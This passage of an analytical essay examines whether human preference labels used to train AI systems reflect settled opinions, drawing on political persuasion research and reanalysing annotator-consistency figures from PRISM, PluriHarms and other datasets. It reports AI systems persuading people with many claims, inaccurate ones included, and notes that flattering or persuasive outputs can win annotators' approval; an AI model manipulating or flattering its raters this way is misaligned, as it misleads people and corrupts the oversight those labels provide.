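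Speed and length account for much of the AI systems' advantage over people. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the systems write messages about as short and slow as the debaters', the effect fell by 4.2 points and was no different from that of the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in an average conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the restricted messages were also shorter and slower, so it is unclear how much the claims themselves contributed.

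Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were poor at telling which persuaders made things up. One explanation, based on Zaller's model, is that each claim adds a consideration on the same side, and a person who knows little about a subject has few others to set against it. Hackenburg and colleagues list two other possibilities. A person who sees more claims may be more likely to come across one they find convincing, or may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

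### Whether knowledge or a strong initial view limits the effect

The most direct way to test whether settled opinions limit persuasion would be to measure how settled each person's opinion is before a message, then compare how far the message moves people with different scores. Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's knowledge of each issue beforehand. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable people.

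This is weaker evidence for the reply to the ceiling argument than it looks. It compares AI with human persuaders, so it does not establish that AI had a larger effect on people who knew less. For example, AI might have moved both groups by 14 points, while humans moved them by 7.0 and 8.6 points. Issue knowledge is also an imperfect measure of a settled opinion, since someone can know a lot about a policy and be undecided, or know very little and firmly oppose it.

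People's initial positions made a larger difference. The AI systems' advantage was 8.7 points among people who started with relatively low agreement and 3.7 points among those who started with relatively high agreement. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, which could explain part of this gap. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who oppose a position can't be persuaded.

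Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. Some of those who switched would probably have done so without any persuasion, as Jenke and King's repeated questions suggest. But such random changes should be about equally common in both cases, so they cannot easily explain the 16.5-point difference.

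### Groups that move together

Kalla and Broockman's own canvassing experiments had no consistent effect on independents, whether or not they leaned towards a party. If party loyalty makes people resist persuasion, independents should be easier to sway. The result counts more against party loyalty as an explanation than against prior knowledge, because independents had heard much the same election news as everyone else.

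Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The effects were small and much the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in primaries and the general election, and in closely contested states and elsewhere. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock concluded from many survey experiments that when different groups receive the same information, their opinions usually move in the same direction by similar amounts, even if they started far apart.

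These results are a problem for the resistance axiom in Zaller's model, which predicts that well-informed people will reject messages that conflict with their predispositions. They also cast doubt on the contrast between settled and unsettled opinions, because if people on both sides of a divisive issue accept new information to about the same degree, a firm position may block persuasion less than is assumed in the reply to the ceiling argument.

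Democrats and Republicans can hold opposite views of a candidate and still know the candidate equally well. If existing knowledge limits persuasion, messages about that candidate should move both groups by the same small amount. Coppock's finding is therefore compatible with larger effects on unfamiliar subjects. The similar results for primaries and the general election fit Kalla and Broockman's account less well, although Trump and Hillary Clinton were already famous during the 2016 primaries.

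Groups can also respond differently to the same message. In North Carolina, the leaflet about the governor's race criticised the Republican incumbent for supporting a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move towards his Democratic opponent and white voters away from him. Kalla and Broockman caution that rare exceptions like this could be statistical flukes, but the organisation had not expected the difference and learned of it only by running the experiment.

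A settled opinion can even help a persuader. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group identified voters who shared its position and sent them letters explaining that the Republican senator did not consistently agree with them. The letters corrected many voters' beliefs about him and moved their votes by 3.9 points. The voters' existing opinion on abortion gave them a reason to change their minds about the senator, so the campaign did not need to change that opinion.

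### Following a party to a new position

Party loyalty can also make opinions on policy easier to change. In Geoffrey Cohen's 2003 experiments, students judged either a generous or a strict welfare policy. When they weren't told the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When they were told which policy their party supported, they mostly agreed with their party, whether the policy was generous or strict.

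Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found something similar in 2019, using the fact that Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. They told people about one position or the other, chosen at random. Many Republicans moved in whichever direction Trump was said to favour, especially those who knew little about politics or identified strongly with the party.

Converse found that party identification is much more stable than most opinions on policy. These experiments suggest that voters' loyalty to a party is often stable, while their opinion on a particular policy can change when the party's position does. An outside campaign that argues against the party may therefore fail to persuade voters whom a trusted party leader could persuade easily. The small effects of ordinary campaign messages do not show that every persuader would have small effects.

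### How long the changes last

Effects that campaign experiments found well before an election usually disappeared. Kalla and Broockman compiled four cases in which researchers measured opinions both immediately after the campaign's contact and later. In three of them, the campaign also repeated the contact closer to the election. The figures are effects on support in percentage points.

| Contact and election | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
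|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, state legislatures | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, state governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislative special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the immediate effects of early contact differ reliably from zero. The effect of the television advertisements faded within a week. The late results fit Kalla and Broockman's theory that persuasion becomes harder once voters have heard from both sides, but some are imprecise. The late estimate for the letters, for example, is compatible with an effect as large as the early one.

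One of their own experiments offers weak evidence that changes may last longer without party labels. Canvassing in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor raised support for a candidate by about 11 points a week later and by about 9 points in the last week of the campaign. But the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and nobody ran the same test on a ballot measure. It is therefore still unclear whether persuasion lasts longer when people start without a settled opinion.

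The effects of AI conversations also fade, though some remain measurable for months. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In the 2025 experiments on 707 issues, between 36% and 42% remained after one month.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the opinion studies answered, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but its results held up when they adjusted for people who did not return.

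They argue that inattention or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain such lasting effects. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show that the other 11 points were real changes of mind, since a wish to please could also have faded.

A separate experiment on donations gives better evidence that the immediate effects went beyond what people said. After a conversation with an AI system or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, people who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The researchers detected neither effect when they offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

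A persuasion effect that vanishes before people vote does not help an election campaign. But the immediate effect is the one that matters when people act on a judgment right away, as these donors did and as annotators do when they label an output they have just read.

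## How labelling differs from being interviewed, and what each theory predicts

Survey respondents and annotators must both give an answer on demand, but annotators follow written rules and can see what they are judging. In September 2026, Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* described how OpenAI's contractors review ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt and summarises what the user wants in one sentence. The contractor then compares four responses, noting at least three points where they meet or miss the behaviour expected of the model, scores each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and justifies the choice in writing.

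The chip company NVIDIA has published its guidelines for a similar task. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators judged over 40,000 pairs of responses from 17 AI models.

### Reading instead of remembering

People who answer a survey question about foreign aid depend on what they happen to remember about it. Annotators can reread the outputs, so chance recall affects them less. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about an abstract preference.

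Annotators cannot have a stored preference between two texts they have never seen. They can bring to the task only an opinion on the subject or a standard for judging such texts, for example that accuracy matters more than style. A label expresses a settled opinion if the annotator used one of these to choose.

The guidelines supply much of the standard. Wang and colleagues told annotators to weigh overall helpfulness most, then correctness, then clarity, and to consider length or complexity only to break a tie. One of their examples asks who won the 2024 European football championship. A response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that gets both right but names England. Annotators receive these considerations shortly before they judge, as respondents do when they construct an answer. But the considerations are the same for every item, which should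 make labels more consistent. They may also shift all the labels in one direction without making them contradict each other, much as Jenke and King's repeated prompts shifted answers.

A rule can produce a label even when the annotator has no preference. Annotators who consider two responses tied must still choose, and the guidelines tell them to favour the shorter one slightly. An indifferent annotator who follows this rule gives the same label as someone who prefers the shorter response, and would probably give it again a month later.

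### Training, pay and time

Developers often choose annotators for their expertise. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics items and software engineering experience for code. Experts are more likely to have settled standards in their own field, which makes their labels less like survey answers constructed on the spot.

Training can also change labels without changing what annotators value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a driving game that awards points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One clip may end with more points while another shows better decisions, so two people who want the same thing from the game can prefer different clips. Training people to compare either the points or the decisions changed which clips they chose.

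Training may also affect how strongly annotators say they prefer a response. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from Scale AI most often called one response "better", while those from another company, Translated, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, perhaps without meaning to, to give stronger judgments. However, Translated's annotators worked on prompts in other languages, and those prompts may have been easier and produced smaller differences between responses.

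High agreement in a published dataset is only weak evidence that annotators had settled opinions, because the developers may have removed disagreements. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. After filtering, agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

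Pay gives annotators a reason to make an effort. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that raters of Google's AI in the United States earned $16 to $21 an hour, while one ChatGPT reviewer told the news site 404 Media that the work paid more than $50. But deadlines limit how much effort annotators can make. One Google rater had her time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15, according to a Guardian article reposted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In those 15 minutes, she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

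Answers in Jenke and King's surveys stopped becoming more consistent after ten seconds, and fifteen minutes is far longer than that. But at a minute per claim, a response with 30 checkable claims would take half an hour to verify. Annotators who run short of time will probably rely on features they can judge quickly, such as fluency or layout, which makes their labels more like constructed answers.

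Some annotators put little effort into their choices. One contractor admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. This is one anonymous account, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Random choices would look like nonattitudes in the data even if the annotator had a clear opinion.

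### What annotators can check or skip

Wang and colleagues allowed annotators to use a search engine but not AI tools. If a search settles the question, the label depends on the facts, and the annotator's opinions matter little. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) similarly reports that, in surveys, changes in wording and order affect questions about opinions more than questions about facts. Wang and colleagues also told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and those not hired for coding to skip tasks that required it.

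In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that contractors rating Gemini, Google's chatbot, could no longer skip prompts far outside their expertise. Under new instructions, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

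The change resembles removing the "don't know" option from a survey. A rater who cannot assess advice on chemotherapy can still judge whether it is well organised, but anyone who sees only the score may think it rates the advice itself. By contrast, the annotation form in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, includes an "unsure" option.

### Arguments that come with the output

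Annotators are paid to read the outputs, so they receive nearly all the arguments, unlike much of the audience for political messages. They are also less able to resist those arguments in the way Zaller's model describes, because most outputs have no party label to show them that an argument conflicts with their predispositions. The considerations they recall most easily are the most recent ones, which come from the outputs. For these reasons, labels on unfamiliar subjects are more like constructed answers and easier to influence.

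Guidelines can give annotators some resistance. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's reviewers look out for excessive flattery and for replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person with feelings. A warning about flattery can help an annotator resist it, much as a party label helps a voter resist an argument from the other side, but guidelines protect only against the tactics they cover. One reviewer also said that the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile.

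Comparing outputs also provides some protection, because a persuasive style that both outputs share gives an annotator no reason to choose one over the other. But if only one output has the style, the annotator may choose it for that reason, and training will then make the style more common.

The objection that Zaller's model describes people sampling from memory, whereas labelling depends on perception and reading, is convincing for visible defects but less so for advice. An annotator who notices a wrong date or a muddled paragraph does not need to search for considerations. To judge whether a plan is prudent, however, an annotator has to imagine what could go wrong. Someone with no experience will think mainly of the problems mentioned in the outputs, whether they recall these at the end or update their evaluation as they read.

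The objection does affect what to expect when annotators repeat a task. An annotator who rereads the same two outputs sees the same arguments again, and so may give the same label without having a settled opinion. Giving the first label could also create the opinion they express in the second. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain.

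### Missing opinions in three roles

Whether it matters that an annotator has no opinion depends on which of the three roles described by Coyne the annotator has.

If the job is to apply the designers' standard, the annotator's personal opinion is irrelevant. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. Someone with no view on a subject can do this job well if the instructions cover the case. Otherwise, the annotator must guess what the designers would want, and a persuasive output can influence that guess.

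Annotators who give evidence about a fact need a way to find it out more than they need a prior opinion. Combining their judgments works best if they make mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If the same misleading paragraph causes all three to make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and adding annotators misled in the same way will not help.

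Annotators can also serve as a sample of their community, as evidence of what it thinks. In that case, the fact that an annotator has no opinion is part of the finding, and a form that requires a choice hides it.

A lack of existing opinions is most troublesome when annotators have authority to decide on the public's behalf, because the public may have no preference for them to represent. But Coyne compares such annotators to a small legislature, and legislators may form opinions during a debate. On this view, a constructed judgment can be legitimate if the people making it hear opposing arguments, though annotators who read only the system's outputs may not hear any.

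Coyne adds that instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI asked annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose idea of harm counted. If one annotator applied company policy and another applied their own values, they could disagree even if both had firm opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating a question would not reveal this problem, because each person could apply their own interpretation consistently.

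### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares three hypotheses about annotators who judge the same pair of outputs. "No opinion" is Converse's strict version, in which people choose at random. The predictions assume that annotators pay attention and that the choice has no factually correct answer.

| Test | No opinion | Constructed answer | Settled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest agreement | About 50% | From just above 50% to very high, depending on how one-sided the considerations are | High, even under changed conditions |
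| Rewording the outputs or question without changing the substance | No shift towards either output | Shift towards whichever output the new wording brings more reasons for | Little shift, apart from ordinary response effects |
| Swapping the order of the outputs | No shift | Some shift, largest when the outputs are closely matched | Little shift |
| New arguments for one output | No shift | Large shift towards that output | Small shift, unless the argument appeals to the existing opinion |
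| Stated strength of preference | Unrelated to whether the label recurs | Predicts repetition while the same considerations are in mind | Predicts repetition on another day and under another wording |

High test-retest agreement rules out random choice but does not distinguish a constructed answer from a settled opinion. A label that recurs under identical conditions but changes after a new argument is a better sign of construction. Ghafouri and colleagues propose using repetition to detect nonattitudes, rewording to detect constructed preferences, and changes of order to detect careless answers. Each test alone can mislead. For example, an annotator who always picks the output on the left will be perfectly consistent until someone swaps the order.

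The procedure in *PrivacyAlign* could be adapted to test whether new arguments change annotators' judgments. In the existing procedure, annotators submit a preference and an explanation before they see an AI-written comparison of the responses. Researchers could show the comparison to a random subset of annotators, then ask everyone to judge the pair again. The group without the comparison would show how many labels change when annotators simply judge the same pair twice.

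The hypotheses can also be true of different parts of the same judgment. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI responses, and finds stable differences in how heavily people weighted various features, although estimates for individuals were hard to reproduce. An annotator might have a settled preference for brief answers and still construct a judgment about which of two brief answers gives better advice.

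### A football result, patient records and abortion

An annotator who has never followed football can look up who won the 2024 European championship, and every careful annotator should then choose the response that names Spain. Their labels should be stable in all the tests, as settled opinions would be, although the annotators may have had no opinion before the task. A persuasive output can do little to change their labels if they check the answer. But it might make them less likely to check, and people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments found false claims about as persuasive as true ones.

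Suppose an annotator who knows little about databases compares two plans for moving a clinic's patient records to a new system. Output A recommends moving everything in one weekend and gives four reasons. Output B recommends running the old and new systems together for three months and gives two. The annotator is meant to provide evidence about which plan would work but cannot test either one.

If the annotator starts with one consideration on each side, accepts all six reasons and answers from one picked at random, the probability of choosing A is

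(1 + 4) / (2 + 6) = 62.5%

A database engineer who starts with ten considerations on each side and accepts the same six reasons has a 14/26 (54%) chance of choosing A. Two more reasons for B, even weak ones, would bring both annotators back to 50% if they accepted them. An engineer might also reject some reasons, or have a settled rule never to move medical records without a tested way to reverse the move. The same pair of outputs can therefore get a constructed label from one annotator and a settled one from another, so it matters whether developers use specialists for such items.

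Most annotators probably have settled opinions on abortion, as the long American panel described by Zaller suggests. If two replies argue for opposite sides, annotators can easily recognise which one conflicts with their views, so their labels should be stable and little affected by new arguments. A system could still gain approval by agreeing with whatever most of its annotators already believe.

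If both replies try to be neutral, an annotator's settled opinion on abortion may not determine which one they choose. They might have no view on whether an AI system should present both sides at equal length or decline to discuss the subject. The wording of the replies could then affect their choice. *SurveyMan* (2014) cites a 2005 survey on another moral issue, in which 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide".

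Coyne argues that annotators should have authority over how AI systems handle political controversies, and should therefore be representative of the public. If so, their disagreement is part of the result, and filtering can hide it. Suppose three of five annotators rate one reply on abortion much better than an opposing reply, and the other two do the reverse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* would keep only the three matching labels and record a strong preference, with no sign of the disagreement.

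## Repeated and reworded ratings in preference datasets

Testing these predictions requires people to judge the same output more than once, which developers rarely ask them to do. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two published datasets for cases where the same person had rated identical or very similar material. They found a good deal of instability in these ratings, but several of their headline figures are weaker evidence than they first appear.

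### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types, each with its own check and remedy.

| Type | What lies behind the label | Sign to look for | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonattitude | No preference | Scores change when the same item comes up again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot | Scores change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
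| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or misuse of the scale | Scores depend on order or clash with obvious quality | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes, perhaps not fully formed | Scores hold steady under all conditions | Train on it |

They also propose checking whether a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value are consistent. On a 100-point scale, they treat two scores as consistent if the scores differ by no more than about 15 points.

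Constructed and random answers can both change when an item is repeated or reworded, so the signs do not separate the types as neatly as the table suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nonattitudes and constructed preferences overlap, and they distinguish them by the item's content. They call an unstable rating a nonattitude if the item gives nobody a plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference if people could reasonably judge the item in several ways. Converse used "nonattitude" for people who had no opinion on a question, whereas here the term depends mainly on the item being rated.

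### Identical replies with different scores

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced the first dataset, PRISM, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people and asked each to hold six conversations with AI models on subjects of their own choosing. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The person scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 that the person could not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn.

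Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the message, the reply and the model were all identical, yet the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They classified these 44 pairs as follows.

| Content | Nonattitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine |
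|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words.

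The 57% is a share of these 44 pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores differed. Without the number of identical pairs that people scored consistently, it is impossible to calculate how often someone changes their score for the same reply, let alone what share of all labels are nonattitudes. The pairs are also not independent. The three scores for "Hello" presumably make up three of the 44 pairs, since each can be compared with the other two.

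The split between types also depends on how the researchers interpreted the content. The average difference in scores was 36.5 points for nonattitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences, so the scores barely distinguish them. The pattern in the table is regular partly because of the rule that a greeting offers no basis for a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they interpreted the cases and could not observe what people were thinking.

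A more ordinary explanation for the unstable greeting scores is that a person may consider the reply adequate every time but have no rule for what number an adequate greeting deserves. That person might still prefer it to a rude reply every time. Many preference labels record this kind of choice, which can be stable even when scores vary.

Unstable scores for greetings are also weak evidence of how annotators judge unfamiliar advice. Among the 18 pairs about opinions, ethics, politics or tasks, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 13 as constructed and none as nonattitudes. This is consistent with people forming real but changeable judgments on such material, although it again depends on reading the content.

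### Rival replies on the same screen

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the identical items as ratings from separate occasions, but Kirk and colleagues' procedure could produce identical items on a single screen. After the first turn, people saw two replies from one model, and a model answering a short message could easily write the same thing twice. In one published example, a person thanked the model for its advice and scored two identical replies 100 and 50. A message of thanks normally comes partway through a conversation, so the two copies may well have appeared together. If so, the different scores would not show that the person's opinion had changed over time.

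Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have left it there.

When the repeats came from different conversations, the other replies on the screen may have affected the scores. For example, a plain greeting may score higher beside three clumsy ones than beside three lively ones. People also knew they were judging rival models, so some probably used the slider to rank the replies. They could rank replies consistently and still give the same reply very different scores. Kirk and colleagues hid the slider's numbers partly to keep scores in one conversation from influencing those in the next, but they acknowledge that their scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

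### Two inconsistency rates for PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the overall rate was 19.9% and that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. They conclude that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent.

The overall rate of inconsistency can differ greatly from the median annotator's rate. Suppose two annotators have one pair each, both inconsistent, and a third has eight pairs, all consistent. The overall rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, but the median annotator's rate is 100%.

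That probably didn't happen here, because the same table gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all the PRISM pairs. If 547 of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by more than 60 on average, yet the 44 identical pairs averaged only 35. The median and the average therefore seem to come from another set of pairs. An appendix describes a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, a rate close to the median.

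The size of the larger set suggests that Ghafouri and colleagues matched items by message alone, in which case most of the pairs would be different replies to the same message. The set has roughly 31 pairs for each of about 1,400 people. People who wrote their own messages in six conversations would seldom have repeated nearly the same message often enough to produce 31 pairs. But four replies to one message make six pairs, so six conversations make 36. Kirk and colleagues had asked people to give different replies different scores.

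The 19.9% is therefore the more useful PRISM figure, but only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, some of the score differences may reflect real differences in the text.

### Reworded requests about reactors and software

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 (illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (illustrated by a question about trafficking children). Because people rated requests and not replies, their ratings are closer to safety judgments than to a choice between outputs. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, with 64% from the middle of the range, so people probably found these harder to judge than ordinary requests.

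Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in the dataset, which gave them 673 comparisons between two scores from the same person. In 240 of these (35.7%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. But in four of the seven pairs, one request was worse than the other. In one pair, for example, the worse request asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In about 106 comparisons, people scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, which Ghafouri and colleagues themselves regard as correct. If these are left out of the 240, the rate falls to about 20% of the 673 comparisons.

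This count uses the definitions in their appendix. They can't have applied the definitions in the main text, because those would imply at least 255 differences of more than 15 points among these four pairs, and all seven pairs together produced only 240.

The other three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only the wording differed.

| Subject of the request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | People whose scores differed by over 30 |
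|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Across the three, 16.7% of comparisons differed by more than 30 points. But nobody rated the same wording twice, so it is unclear how many of these people would have changed their score even if the wording had stayed the same.

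The averages are more informative for anyone interested in persuasion. Many people gave the two requests about the app very different scores, but the changes almost cancelled out, so choosing the wording would have made little difference on average. With the reactor, the second wording lowered the average harm score by about 15 points, which random changes in 91 people's ratings would be unlikely to do.

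The first reactor request was about ignoring alarms, and the second was about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored them 100 and 0. An engineer would recognise that both are dangerous, but to most people "maximise power output" may sound like a normal aim for a power station. Zaller's model predicts this for an unfamiliar subject, where the wording of the request supplies many of the considerations. But this is only one pair, and the requests differ enough that a careful reader could score them differently.

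Ghafouri and colleagues repeated two of these comparisons in their own survey. One produced a statistically significant shift, but only 15 people took part.

### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that unstable ratings lean toward lower harm scores. They divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Across individuals, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If inconsistent people really are more lenient, collecting more labels will not remove the bias.

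This result depends on how they measured inconsistency. They did not use repeated or reworded requests. For each person and each theme, such as child harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random selection of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores within a theme vary as much as their scores on unrelated requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

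The strict annotators may have looked consistent because people who rate everything near the top have little room to vary. The ratio partly allows for this, because their scores vary little across all requests as well as within each theme. But the problem remains for people who rate only certain themes near the top.

Suppose two people rate five requests on one theme, ranging from nearly harmless to dangerous, and each person's scores across the whole dataset have a variance of 1,000. The first gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. These scores also have a variance of 1,000, so the ratio of her variance within the theme to her overall variance is 1. The second finds the whole theme alarming and gives 85, 90, 95, 100 and 100, which have a variance of 42.5, so his ratio is 0.04. By this measure he is far more consistent, but she may have been distinguishing between mild and serious requests, and might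 give the same five scores a month later.

Li and colleagues built their dataset to include requests at many levels of harm, so annotators had good reason to score requests on the same theme differently. The link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore arise because strict annotators give high scores to every request on a worrying subject. A retest with identical requests could show whether lenient annotators are also less reliable.

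Ghafouri and colleagues use the same measure to claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of both counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but the filtering they describe accounts only for the 17.

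Some labels would probably change even if the halves were chosen at random. When 55% of annotators consider a request harmful, a panel of five has a 41% chance of reaching the opposite verdict, and PluriHarms contains many borderline requests. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 changes to attribute to consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

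### Replies to the inattention and noise objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain inconsistent ratings. The inconsistencies remain among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and they vary with wording and content.

Attention checks catch people who ignore the questions, but not people who read the hundredth request quickly. In Jenke and King's experiments, answers became much less consistent when people had only a few seconds, even though they were taking part normally. The link with content is also weak evidence in PRISM, because the researchers used content to decide the type.

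PluriHarms offers a better argument against inattention as the cause of inconsistent ratings. Inconsistency ratios varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008), and background characteristics such as age, education and politics predicted them poorly. If a group of careless annotators had caused the inconsistency, they should have been erratic on every theme. But themes that contain a wider range of requests will also have higher ratios, so these results do not rule out inattention.

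The other main objection is that a better statistical model of noise could handle unstable labels. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency is linked to leniency, whereas a standard noise model assumes that errors fall equally on both sides of the true value. That link is doubtful for the reasons above. The 15-point shift in the reactor scores is better evidence for their reply. A statistical model could correct for such a shift only if annotators had rated the request in several wordings, and preference datasets usually contain just one.

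### Personal-assistant replies judged again after three days

A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember personal details, avoids several of these problems because people made choices and a known amount of time passed. Participants supplied questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, then compared two replies to each question. The model had used facts about the participant in only one of the replies. Participants could rate either reply much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same.

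Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called one reply much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called one slightly better.

The agreement formulas used for Converse's panel give 68% agreement if 36% of the choices reflect fixed preferences and the rest are coin tosses, or if every choice follows an 80-to-20 lean toward one reply. In the first case, almost two thirds of the labels carry no information about which reply the person prefers, while in the second, every label carries some.

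The sample is too small to conclude much more. If all 75 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 78%. That corresponds to a share of fixed preferences from 14% to 56%, or to leans from 69:31 to 87:13. The true uncertainty is greater because the choices came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

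People could also call the replies "about the same", which complicates the calculation. In all 75 pairs, the person had originally preferred one reply, and a tie the second time seems to have counted as a failure to repeat. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main study. If they were as common in the retest, more than half of the 24 failures were ties and about ten were reversals. When people chose a side both times, agreement would then be about 83%. The agreement formulas assume two options, so they probably make these preferences look less stable than they were.

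Even so, the result is notable because the conditions favoured stability. People were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected pairs whose replies differed substantially. People repeated their choices somewhat less often than in Jenke and King's surveys, where 77% gave the same answer within minutes, and about as often as in Converse's panel, where the typical figure was 65% after two years. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but nothing here suggests that choosing between two AI replies is far more reliable than answering a survey question.

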